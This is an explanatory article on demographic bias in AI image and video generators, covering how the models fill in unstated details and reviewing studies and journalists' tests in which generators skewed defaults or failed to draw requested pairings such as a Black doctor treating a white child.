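# Demographic bias in AI-generated images and text, and why some requested people fail to appear

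## How do image and text generators decide what a person looks like?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. In 2023, the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev asked one such model, Midjourney, for pictures of Black African doctors caring for white children. According to Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023), almost all of the more than 350 images showed Black children instead, although Midjourney could draw Black African doctors or suffering white children when he asked for either alone.

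The episode is an example of demographic bias in generative AI. Programs that make images or text tend to give certain roles to certain kinds of people. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) found that software developers come out as pale men, housekeepers as women and poor people as dark-skinned. The study mainly examined Stable Diffusion, a model whose components are all openly documented. Bias can appear when the user hasn't specified what kind of person to show and also, as with the doctors, when the user has. Understanding why these are separate problems requires a rough idea of how the generators work.

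### From captioned pictures to a new one

A text-to-image model learns from images paired with captions, most of which come from the web. LAION-400M, a public dataset, contains 400 million of these pairs, drawn from an archive of web pages. Its captions are alt text, which web pages provide for readers who cannot see the images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports that people large enough to label appear in about 107.5 million of the images, more than a quarter of those the researchers could still retrieve.

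Hardly anyone wrote these captions to teach a program what people look like. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that the text beside a portrait may describe the sitter's pose or give only her name, birth year and home city, and that web pages use alt text in ways that stray far from the guidelines. The picture still gives the model details that the caption omits. If a thousand pictures show male engineers and their captions mention the job but not the gender, the model learns to associate "engineer" with men.

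Many image generators, Stable Diffusion among them, are diffusion models, which learn by removing noise. In training, software blends an image with random static:

noisy image = a × image + b × noise

The weight a shrinks and b grows as the blend gets noisier. The model receives the blend and the caption and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise, averaged over millions of pairs. When the blend is nearly all static, the caption is the main clue to the picture underneath, so the estimate with the lowest average error leans toward the pictures that usually accompanied such a caption.

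Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, divide a text-to-image system into a text encoder, an image generator and a link between them. The text encoder turns the prompt (the user's words) into numbers. Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure random noise, then estimates the noise and removes some of it, often repeating this tens of times. At every step, the link passes the encoded prompt to the generator, and a setting called guidance controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. Broad shapes form before fine detail. Because each run starts from different noise, the same prompt can produce a woman in one run and a man in the next.

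Some image generators don't use denoising. GPT Image 1, which OpenAI released in 2025, predicts each part of a picture from the parts already finished, according to *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*. OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) describes it as "natively multimodal", meaning that one model handles both words and pictures. The result is still a random draw whose odds depend on the prompt and the training data.

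Language models build text part by part in much the same way. Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Suppose the text reads "The engineer opened" and the model gives "the" 50%, "his" 30%, "her" 10% and everything else the remaining 10%. The software picks one at random in those proportions (a setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten them), adds it to the text and computes new probabilities. Early picks constrain later ones. Once the software has picked "his", "he" becomes far more likely than "she" in the next sentence, and the engineer stays a man to the end of the story.

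### A language model in front of the image model

In many current products, a language model processes the user's words before an image is generated. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, says that when developers request a picture through a conversational model, the model automatically revises the prompt. In the guide's example, a user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The original didn't make clear who wore the scarf, but the revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. Google offers a similar tool for its Imagen models, and Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* lists it as on by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and Imagen 4. The *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide* says that ChatGPT can also change a prompt before the image model receives it, and is more likely to do so when the prompt lacks description.

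A prompt rewriter that can specify who wears a scarf can also specify whether a doctor is a woman. Testing a chat product therefore tests both the rewriter and the image generator, and an odd result may come from either. OpenAI returns the revised prompt to developers, so they can check what the rewriter changed, but Google returns it only when the original has fewer than 30 words.

### What "25% women" means

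Conditional probability is the usual way to describe these tendencies. It is the share of cases with some property, counted only among the cases that meet a condition. For the share of women among images captioned "engineer", one divides:

P(woman | "engineer") = images captioned "engineer" that show a woman ÷ all images captioned "engineer"

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 pictures of people, 500 show women. Forty pictures have "engineer" in the caption, and ten of those show women. Women therefore make up 50% of the whole collection but only 25% of the engineers. A dataset can contain as many women as men and still associate engineering with men, so balancing the overall numbers may not change that association.

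*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports that women made up 25% of the people in training images whose captions mention an engineer, but 10% in Stable Diffusion's own pictures of engineers. This looks like bias amplification, a stronger skew in the output than in the training data, but the amplification was minimal when the training captions themselves were used as prompts. The model conditions on the whole prompt, and a caption that mentions an engineer usually has other words in it.

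Such percentages also describe results over many runs. If a model draws women in 25% of its engineer pictures, four pictures in a row will all show men about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). At 10% women, the figure is about 66%. A user who gets four men learns very little about which of the two models produced them. Auditors therefore generate many images per prompt. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran each of four prompts 400 times on each of two commercial models, for 3,200 images in all.

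Generated faces don't belong to real people, so they have no self-identified gender or race, and researchers seldom have that information for millions of web photographs either. They instead record perceived gender and race, which a person or a classifier assigns from appearance, usually in coarse categories. Balestri used software to classify every face as a man or a woman. Bianchi and colleagues used two genders and three races (White, Black and Asian) to match American labor statistics. Girrbach and colleagues used male and female, with "mixed" and "unclear" for images that fit neither, and seven labels for race or ethnicity: Black, East Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White.

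These labels are more reliable for gender than for race and ethnicity. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 images that their classifier had already labeled. The people and the classifier never disagreed over whether someone was a man or a woman, though they sometimes differed over which images were too unclear to label. They agreed much less on race and ethnicity. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labelers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between the people and the classifier. The classifier therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement was very high. Distinguishing between White, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people was particularly difficult. A finding that a model draws few women therefore rests on more reliable labels than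 a finding that it draws few Hispanic people. Studies that sort everyone into men and women also cannot count non-binary people.

### What the prompt leaves out

A photorealistic picture of a face has to show a skin color, but text can leave a person's skin color and sex unstated. A story may refer to "the engineer" for paragraphs before the writer has to choose a name or pronoun.

Prompts leave out much more than what people look like. Hutchinson and colleagues call this underspecification, and argue that any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information. An image of a man counting money in a car must show some country's banknotes and a steering wheel on one side or the other, even if the prompt mentions neither. Bianchi and colleagues make the same point about bias, arguing that the model has to fill in every unstated feature of what it draws, and does so according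 to the norms of its training.

An image generator can partly avoid choosing what the engineer looks like by showing them from behind or in heavy shadow. Hutchinson and colleagues discuss making images deliberately ambiguous, as well as returning a varied set instead of a single picture. With a varied set, somebody still has to choose how much variety to include and in what proportions.

Generators have to fill in details that the user leaves out. Whether this is a problem depends on which details they add and whether those details replace any that the user did state.

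### Open prompts and explicit prompts

An open prompt, such as "an engineer" or "a person", does not state the gender, race or age of the person to be shown. A model's default is the mix of people it produces over many runs of an open prompt. Defaults depend on the model and on the exact wording. In Balestri's audit, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men in 99.2% of its pictures of "a human being" but in only 27.5% of those of "someone". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced women at least 86% of the time for all four wordings tested. Balestri did not ask either model for a particular kind of person, so these figures describe only their defaults. A model that draws almost only women for "someone" may still draw a man every time a user requests one.

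Even when a prompt states those attributes, the model can fail to follow it. Bianchi and colleagues found both a skewed default and this kind of failure in Stable Diffusion. The prompt "a poor person" produced dark-skinned faces. When they asked for "a white poor person", most of the images still showed darker skin, now with features such as blue eyes added. They give no count, so it is hard to judge how often the request failed. A requested combination is an unreachable case if the model never or almost never produces it. The best-known example is Alenichev's Black doctor with a white patient.

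If a prompt asks for a white child, every picture should show one, and anyone can spot an error in a single picture. When a prompt asks for an engineer, a man or a woman is an equally acceptable answer, so any fault lies in the proportions across many pictures. Judging those proportions requires a baseline, such as the training data, the actual workforce or equal shares. People who agree on every number can still disagree about which baseline to use.

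The first place to look for the cause of a skewed default is the frequencies in the captioned images, along with anything in training, sampling or rewriting that exaggerates them. That account is incomplete for an explicit prompt, because the user supplied the information and something lost or overrode it. A rewriter may have changed the request, or the text encoder may have blurred who was treating whom. The link to the image generator may also never have learned to put those people in those positions, a task known as role binding. Chang and colleagues found that DALL·E 3, an earlier OpenAI model, repeatedly failed on scenes whose objects and relations were each common but whose combination was rare, even when no demographic stereotype was involved.

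Adding the word "woman" to a prompt usually shifts a default immediately, whether the user or a rewriter adds it. This doesn't help in an unreachable case, where the word is already in the prompt and has failed. Fixing unreachable cases would not fix defaults either, since a model that put every requested person in the right place could still draw nine male engineers out of ten when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

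## Which requested combinations of people have generators failed to produce?

Alenichev studies the pictures that illustrate global health. Many of them show a white doctor or volunteer helping a poor Black child, which critics call the "white savior" image. In 2023 he, the sociologist Patricia Kingori and the anthropologist Koen Peeters Grietens tried to reverse this image by generating pictures of Black African doctors and healers looking after white children who were sick or poor. They chose Midjourney 5.1 because they had read that it was good at producing photorealistic images.

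### Black doctors and white children

Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but it failed to combine them when given prompts such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children". Researchers then tried more specific prompts, in which the doctors were giving the children food, vaccines or medicine. Michigan Public reports that the researchers never got a Black doctor and a white patient into the same image.

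Midjourney usually got the child's race wrong. Alenichev estimated that the doctors were white in 22 of the more than 350 images, so it got the doctor's race right about 94% of the time. In some images, it got both wrong. The Ethox Centre, the Oxford institute where Kingori works, reports that the prompt "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism" produced a picture of a white doctor helping Black African children, the scene the researchers had wanted to reverse.

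Requests for traditional African healers helping white children were slightly more successful. Of the 152 pictures Midjourney produced, one showed a Black healer holding a white child's hands. The child was shirtless and wore several beaded necklaces, which Alenichev considered a caricature of African dress. In another 25 pictures, the healer was a white man in beads and bold prints.

Accounts of the test differ slightly. *Reflections before the storm* (Alenichev, Kingori and Grietens, 2023) described it in *The Lancet Global Health*. A passage quoted in Axbom's *Generative AI can not generate its way out of prejudice* puts the total at over 300 images and describes the children as "always rendered Black". Michigan Public's article gives over 350 images, with "always" in a photo caption and "almost always" in the main text. The healer picture probably explains the difference in wording, since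 it was the only one in the experiment with a Black figure tending to a white child. If so, the requests for doctors failed every time.

The team also asked for pictures of HIV patients receiving care, and 148 of the 150 patients were Black. The prompt didn't specify race, so this result shows a very lopsided default and not an unmet request, although people often cite the number alongside the others.

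Alenichev said he wasn't designing a rigorous study, and Midjourney didn't respond to questions about how it had generated the images, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The main finding is more reliable, because a pairing that came up even once in 50 tries would have appeared about six times in 300 images.

Midjourney did put Black people in positions of authority for some prompts, as the same three researchers reported in Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024). When they asked version 5.2 for a "British slave trader" 100 times, 96 of the images showed Black people, mostly men, as the trader. For "British slave owner", 81 of 100 images showed a Black owner. "British Empire colonizes Africa" produced Black colonizers in uniform standing amicably beside Black Africans, and version 6.0 depicted Leopold II, the Belgian king who brutalized the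 Congo, as a Black man.

None of these prompts specifies a race, so they aren't strictly explicit, though naming Leopold II clearly implies a white man. Their results make it hard to explain the missing white patients by a simple rule that doctors are white and patients are Black. When a prompt mentioned Africa or slavery, Midjourney tended to fill the picture with Black people, whatever their intended role.

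### The same scene in other generators

AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* compared Midjourney with Adobe Firefly and Kandinsky, a model from the Russian company Sber AI. The reporters asked for a doctor from Ghana talking with a child in the oncology ward of a hospital in Oslo. None of the three produced a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child. Firefly failed even though it seemed to rewrite prompts automatically to vary skin tone and gender.

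AlgorithmWatch's test is weaker evidence than the Midjourney test. Nationality and location are only rough guides to what people look like, and AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that some Ghanaian doctors are light-skinned and some children in Oslo are dark-skinned. The reporters still expected at least one blond, blue-eyed child among the 16 pictures from each generator. They got none, and several other prompts gave the same result. But a generator that produced the pairing once in 20 tries on average would still fail to produce it in all 16 pictures about 44% of the time.

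The writer Per Axbom, who is white, grew up in Liberia and Tanzania and had several Black doctors as a child. He tried the original "photojournalism" prompt in a free web version of Stable Diffusion. After six attempts failed to produce the picture he wanted, he began changing the words. "Black African doctor and white child" still produced a Black child. "White European child" produced a Black doctor and a white child, but the child wore the white coat and stethoscope while the adult wore scrubs. When he added "sick", the child was Black again.

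A reader then told Axbom that Firefly, which had failed on the original prompt, drew the scene within seconds when given "black doctor treating blonde European child hospital". "Blonde" helped in Stable Diffusion too, until Axbom added "in Africa" and got a Black child with blonde hair. He was looking at individual pictures, so some of these changes could be luck. Still, at least two generators could draw the pairing in 2024 if the user found the right words. A generator that fails on one prompt can succeed on another that means nearly the same thing, but the user may not know which word to change.

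### Wealthy Africans and disabled leaders

Generators can also fail on requests for a single person. Bianchi and colleagues had trouble getting Stable Diffusion to show a poor white person or a rich African man. When they asked for "a photo of an African man and his fancy house", they got a simple hut or a broken structure. Changing "fancy house" to "mansion" didn't help. When they described the man as wealthy, he appeared in a suit, but the house stayed the same.

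Stable Diffusion failed to produce the requested scene even though photographs of it existed online. When Bianchi and colleagues searched Google Images for an African man and his mansion, they found a man in opulent African-style clothing in front of an ornate house. Such pictures may still have been rare in the training data.

The same researchers measured how strong some of the model's defaults were. They asked for the face of a software developer 100 times and used CLIP to compare each result with photographs of people who identified as White, Black or Asian. By this measure, 99% of the generated developers were white, compared with 56% of actual software developers in the United States. This default was fairly easy to shift. Adding "from diverse cultures" to the prompt produced a more varied set of developers, whereas adding "wealthy" and "mansion" had not produced a better house for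 the African man.

OpenAI had added measures against stereotyping to DALL·E, and prompts about occupations produced people with a range of skin tones and with both masculine and feminine features. But when Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", DALL·E showed a visibly disabled person listening to somebody else who seemed to be in charge. When they replaced "disabled" with "blonde", it showed the woman leading the meeting.

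Bianchi and colleagues chose these as striking examples and don't report how often each request failed. The DALL·E pictures all came from the first page of results, so finding them didn't take a long search.

Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian filmmaker, found a way around a similar problem in Midjourney. He wanted pictures of stylish older Africans on a fashion runway, but prompts such as "elegant African man on the runway" produced "very tattered-looking, poverty-stricken people", he told NPR. Midjourney also lets users upload pictures to influence the result, so Afegbua adjusted some faces and bodies in Photoshop and uploaded around 40 images, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows. Midjourney then produced older Africans in sumptuous fabrics striding down a catwalk.

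Midjourney could evidently render such people, but Afegbua needed photographs as well as words to get them. A failed prompt therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a generator can't draw what was requested. However, he wanted a certain kind of person rather than two people in contrasting roles, so his method might not have worked for the picture of the Black doctor and the white child. It also took a lot of work, even though his six-word description was already clear.

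### Interracial couples

In April 2024, Mia Sato, a journalist at The Verge, tried dozens of times to get Meta's image generator to show an Asian man with a white woman, using prompts such as "Asian man and Caucasian friend" and "Asian man and white wife". She succeeded once. PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Is Horrible at Generating Mixed-Race Couples* (2024) quotes her account of these attempts. PetaPixel ran a similar prompt and also got Asian couples.

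CNN repeated the test that week and found more failures. Thorbecke reported in *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples* that the generator produced an East Asian couple when asked for an Asian man with a white wife or an Asian woman with a white husband. When CNN asked for a Black woman with a white husband, it produced Black couples. In each case it omitted the white partner, as Midjourney had omitted the white child.

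By April 10, Meta's generator could draw an Asian man with a white woman, though it still failed with certain prompts, according to NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together*. Sato's one success had already shown that the pairing was possible. Because commercial products can change this quickly, any count from one of these systems describes it only at the time of the test.

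WIRED's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) reports a more orderly test of a video generator. The reporters worked with researchers to write 25 prompts and ran each one ten times. For "an interracial relationship", seven of the ten videos showed a Black couple and one appeared to show a white couple. In case the word "interracial" was the obstacle, the reporters also asked for "a couple with one Black partner and one white partner". Half of those videos showed an interracial couple. The other half showed two Black people, one in a white shirt and the other in a black shirt.

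Sora had made the same mistake with a single person. In four of the ten videos for "a white person running", it applied "white" to the clothes instead of the person and showed a Black runner, while every video for "a Black person running" showed someone with very dark skin. Body size was sometimes wrong too, with a runner who was clearly not fat in seven of ten videos for "a fat person running".

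Ten videos per prompt are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Five successes out of ten for the Black and white couple would not be unusual if the true rate were 30% or 70%. The result still shows that Sora's problem was less severe than Midjourney's, because users who asked plainly for an interracial couple could get one after a few tries. OpenAI has since decided to discontinue Sora, as Field reported in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026).

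*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts for comparing models. The researchers tested eight models with openly available weights, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to PixArt-Σ, and generated eight images per prompt. The models followed requests for a man or a woman well but were worse at age, and all of them struggled when a prompt described two people in a relationship. In the researchers' example, the models failed to produce "one East Asian husband with one White wife" but could draw a white husband with an East Asian wife.

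Meta's generator, by contrast, had failed on both versions of that couple when CNN tested it, so it is risky to assume that requests one model can't fulfill will also fail in another. Luo and colleagues also found that the more advanced models in their set followed explicit requests better, except that versions of SDXL compressed to run faster did worse than SDXL itself. All eight models are now fairly old, so the benchmark is a better guide to which requests are difficult than to how often current products fail.

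### Explicit requests in newer models

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic recent comparison of what a model draws by default with what it draws on request. The researchers took stereotypes that people had written for earlier tests of language models and turned each into three prompts. One set is "A person sprinting on a track field", the same sentence with "a Black person", and the same sentence with "a White person". The first prompt shows the model's default, and the other two request the stereotype and its opposite in the same scene.

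The researchers built 1,831 of these trios and used Qwen-Image, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to make three images for each prompt. A second AI model then classified each image as showing the stereotypical attribute, the opposite one or neither. Qwen-Image followed 72% of requests for the stereotype but only 48% of requests for its opposite. In the same test, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium followed 62% and 33%, respectively.

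Qwen-Image failed as completely as Midjourney on one request. It drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and when Dai and colleagues asked for "a woman mover", it still drew a man in every image they sampled.

They then grouped the scenes by how many of the three images for the open prompt had shown the stereotype:

| Model | Open-prompt images showing the stereotype | Request for the stereotype succeeded | Request for the opposite succeeded | Request for the opposite produced the stereotype |
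|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | None | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-Image | One or two | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image | All three | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 26.7% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | One or two | 76.5% | 37.2% | 22.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | All three | 96.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% |

The 97% is weak evidence that Qwen-Image follows prompts, because the model already drew the stereotype in those scenes without being asked. It could have scored nearly as well by ignoring the added word. Requests for the opposite of the stereotype are a better test.

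Surprisingly, those requests didn't succeed less often where the default was stronger, but they failed differently. Failed images usually showed neither attribute when there was no default, and usually showed the stereotype when the default was strong. In scenes with a strong default, Stable Diffusion 3 produced the stereotype more often (47.6%) than the requested opposite (37.8%).

Part of the explanation is that some attributes are hard to recognize in any picture. One trio, for example, asks for a smart chess player and a dumb one. Among images in which the judging model detected one of the two attributes, Qwen-Image produced the requested opposite 93% of the time in scenes without a default and 63% of the time in scenes with the strongest default. For Stable Diffusion 3, the figures are 87% and 44%. Measured this way, users who ask for the opposite are much less likely to get it when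 the scene has a strong default.

These rates apply only to scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned toward the stereotype. Dai and colleagues selected those scenes from an initial 4,705 because they wanted to study defaults. In a sample of the scenes they had rejected, where the model mostly had no such default, requests for the stereotype succeeded 45% of the time and requests for the opposite 54%. So Qwen-Image has no general difficulty with unstereotypical requests. The benchmark covers attributes such as wealth and personality as well as race, gender and age, and each trio changes only one attribute, so it doesn't measure how often a model can draw two people of different races in assigned roles.

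The leading commercial generators may do better, but the available tests don't show whether they do. Dai and colleagues tested GPT Image 2, from OpenAI, and Nano Banana 2, Google's nickname for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, only on the open prompts, which don't include requests that go against a model's default. On a 0-to-5 scale of how strongly an image showed the stereotype, GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, slightly above Qwen-Image's 3.39, and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. GPT Image 2 also matched the description in 99.6% of its images, compared with 87.5% for Qwen-Image, which is a reason to expect it to follow explicit requests better too.

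Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the open prompts, mostly those about race, religion and profession. A test of explicit requests would have to count these failures separately from images that show the wrong person. Balestri's audit of GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image also used only open prompts.

A search of recent preprints found no systematic test of prompts that specify pairings of people on GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro or the current version of Midjourney, though journalists and users may have run informal ones. A few correct pictures of a Black African doctor treating a white child would show that the current Midjourney can produce the scene, but measuring how often the request still fails would require many more images.

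## Whom do generators show when the prompt leaves it open?

Researchers know more about open prompts than about requests for unusual pairings, and some of the evidence comes from fairly recent commercial models. The most detailed evidence is from Balestri's February 2026 audit of GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nicknamed Nano Banana). The audit used four prompts that specified almost nothing about who should appear: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic".

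### "A person" in two commercial models

Both models mostly drew young white adults. Face-analysis software classified 96.4% of the 3,200 people as white. It classified 38 of GPT's 1,600 people as Black and six as Asian. It classified none of Gemini's 1,600 as either, so Gemini's underlying rate for each group is unlikely to be above about 0.2%. The software's age estimates averaged 31.7 for GPT and 26.5 for Gemini, and children and old people rarely appeared.

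By default, GPT drew men 70.6% of the time, while Gemini drew women 93.7% of the time. The pooled figure of 61.5% women describes neither model well.

| Prompt | Women, GPT | Women, Gemini | Two lightest skin types, GPT | Two lightest skin types, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% | 89.3% | 69.4% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% | 94.3% | 28.4% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% | 90.1% | 51.3% |
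| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% | 93.0% | 69.2% |

The skin types come from the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types from palest to darkest. The software corrected for the color of the lighting and measured only skin, not eyes, lips or facial hair. Averaged over the four prompts, about 92% of GPT's people and 55% of Gemini's had one of the two lightest types. So Gemini's "white" people varied quite a lot in skin tone, and "96% white" doesn't mean that 96% were pale. The two darkest types never appeared in GPT's images. In Gemini's, they made up about 6% of people for "an individual" and at most 1% for each of the other three prompts.

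Makeup may account for some of Gemini's darker skin measurements, because the women it generated often wore blush or warm-toned contouring, which the software counted as skin color. But makeup alone is a poor explanation for the differences between prompts. Gemini produced women at least 99% of the time for both "a person" and "someone", yet 28% of the people had light skin for "a person" and 69% for "someone".

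The reason for the opposite gender defaults is unknown. One possible explanation, raised in the audit's discussion, is that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its training data. But it would be strange for a correction meant to increase diversity to leave almost no men and no Black people at all. The audit is still strong evidence against a single default person shared by all image generators, because it found two products that agree almost completely on race but disagree almost completely on gender.

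Both companies have since released newer models, so the exact percentages may well have changed. In *Nano Banana 2.1*, Google presents the model of that name as its best image generator, and OpenAI has moved on to GPT Image 2. Stereotyped defaults haven't disappeared, though. Dai and colleagues found that GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 showed stereotypes about as strongly as the open model Qwen-Image.

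### Doctors by specialty and country

People usually ask for somebody more specific than "a person". In December 2025, Sati Heer-Stavert, a general practitioner and associate clinical professor at the University of Warwick, asked ChatGPT for headshots of doctors in various specialties, according to a BMJ Group press release. Heer-Stavert requested 24 images, eight each of "an NHS doctor", "a UK doctor" and "a US doctor", and named a specialty each time.

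He switched off ChatGPT's saved memory, started a fresh chat for every image and kept the first result. ChatGPT can take earlier messages into account, so someone who asks for eight doctors in one chat might get eight similar people or a deliberately varied set. Fresh chats keep earlier images from influencing later ones. They also match how someone would use ChatGPT if they wanted one picture of a doctor and took the first one offered.

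Six of the 24 doctors were women, and all six worked in obstetrics and gynaecology or in paediatrics. Since there were three groups, ChatGPT must have drawn a woman every time for those two specialties and a man every time for the rest. In the UK, women make up only 63% and 61% of doctors in those two specialties. They make up 40% of all doctors on the UK specialist register.

Twenty-four images is a small sample, but this result is unlikely to be luck. Even if each image in the other specialties had only a 25% chance of showing a woman, 18 men in a row would come up less than 1% of the time. The exercise can't measure how often ChatGPT would draw a female surgeon, because it includes at most one surgeon for each group. It does show a strong tendency to draw only the gender that is the majority in a specialty.

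The difference between "NHS" and "UK" was just as sharp. The NHS is the UK's public health service and employs most of the country's doctors, so the two prompts describe nearly the same people. Yet all the doctors in the NHS images appeared to be from ethnic minorities, while all those in the UK images appeared white. On the specialist register, 58% of doctors identify as white and 28% as Asian or Asian British. Heer-Stavert suggests that the NHS images may emphasize what is distinctive about the workforce rather than its proportions. Pooling the 16 images would have made half the doctors white, which could have made the product seem close to reality.

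Six of the eight US doctors were white men, and the other two were non-white women. Either ChatGPT's language model or its image generator could have produced these patterns.

Other studies of medical images also found that doctors' gender varied by specialty. *Seeing Is Believing?* compared generated images of specialists with trainee doctors in the UK and found few women in surgery and few men in obstetrics and gynaecology. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, critical care doctors were more likely to be women if they treated children rather than adults. That study used DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6 and Stable Diffusion 3, so the pattern isn't limited to ChatGPT.

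Adding a specialty to a prompt can reverse the default gender. *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* reports that when Midjourney 5 and ChatGPT were given the prompt "Nurse taking care of a patient", the nurses were always women, often holding patients' hands and comforting them. When the prompt asked for a critical care nurse, the images showed a man. Testing only "nurse" would have suggested that these products associate the whole profession with women.

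Generators can also skew age and seniority. Generated ophthalmologists were more often white and significantly younger than the real ones in North America, according to *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* reports that light-skinned men predominated in nearly every role in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care, and that senior leaders were the most uniform group.

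### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested whether these defaults weaken as models improve, using four generations of Stable Diffusion. They chose ten historically male-dominated occupations, such as engineer and pilot, and ten historically female-dominated ones, such as nurse and librarian. For each occupation, they wrote five prompts that didn't mention gender and generated 20 images per prompt with each model, for a total of 8,000 images.

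Software classified 76.4% of the people in the images as men. In US workforce data, the average share of men across the same 20 occupations is almost exactly half. Men made up 57.6% of the images even for the ten historically female occupations.

| Model | Men, all occupations | Shortfall of women against US workforce, all occupations | Shortfall, historically female occupations | Average distance from an even split |
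|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 41.1 points | 28.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 39.8 points | 31.5 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 45.9 points | 32.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 26.0 points | 29.1 points |

The first two generations of Stable Diffusion produced images with nearly the same share of men. SDXL was worse than both, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium improved on SDXL but was still worse than the first two. Gupta and Brown point out that SDXL remains one of the most widely adopted versions, so many users don't benefit from the later improvement.

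Women are 48% of scientists in the US workforce data but only 1–18% of those in the images, depending on the model. The workforce category is broad, and the share of women ranges from about 20% in physics to about 75% in psychology. Every model produced a smaller share of women than there is in physics, so women would be underrepresented even if "scientist" meant only physicists. The gaps are also large for social workers, who are 82% women in the workforce and 22% in Stable Diffusion 2.1's images, and for teachers, at 74% and 17%.

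The improvement in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came almost entirely from the historically female occupations. Men's share of images of those occupations fell from 65.5% in SDXL to 45.2%. For the historically male occupations, the reported figures imply a fall from about 96.5% to 95%. Men's share of pilot images rose, from 80–88% in the earlier models to 98%.

It is hard to say whether Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest of the four models, is less stereotyped, because the answer depends on the baseline. SDXL drew mostly men for both "men's jobs" and "women's jobs", while Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew men for "men's jobs" and slightly more women than men for "women's jobs". Its images were therefore closer to the actual workforce than SDXL's, but they also separated the two kinds of work more sharply. Measured against an even split, the ideal used in the last column of the table, Stable Diffusion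 3 Medium is no better than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Some of the figures may be inaccurate. Gupta and Brown's software classified about 40% of SDXL's nurses as men, which is surprising for such a strongly stereotyped job. When other researchers prompted SDXL and five other open models for images of hospital staff, all the nurses were women. Gupta and Brown set their software to return a label even when it couldn't find a face, and some of their prompts were for a person at work, whose face may be small or turned away. One of the two checked 50 images by hand and agreed with the software on 48, but the error rate could still be higher for particular occupations.

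They also ran all four models at 512 by 512 pixels. That suits the first two, but Stability AI designed SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium for 1024 by 1024. This setting could explain part of the apparent change between generations. It is much less likely to explain the overall predominance of men, because every model showed programmers, engineers, firefighters and construction workers as men at least 94% of the time.

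Their finding that the newer models are more sensitive to wording is weaker. It rests on the share of men varying more across the five prompts, with the average standard deviation rising from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But with only 20 images per prompt, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for an occupation split evenly between men and women, and much less for one that is nearly all men. A model with more evenly split occupations would therefore look more sensitive even if the wording had no effect. The audit of GPT and Gemini, which used 400 images per prompt, provides much better evidence that wording matters.

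The software classified 59.1% of all the people as white, ranging from 56.7% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62.0% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In the audit of the commercial models, the same software classified over 96% as white. That audit's prompts didn't mention occupations, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no reason to assume that a commercial product will show a wider range of people than an old open model.

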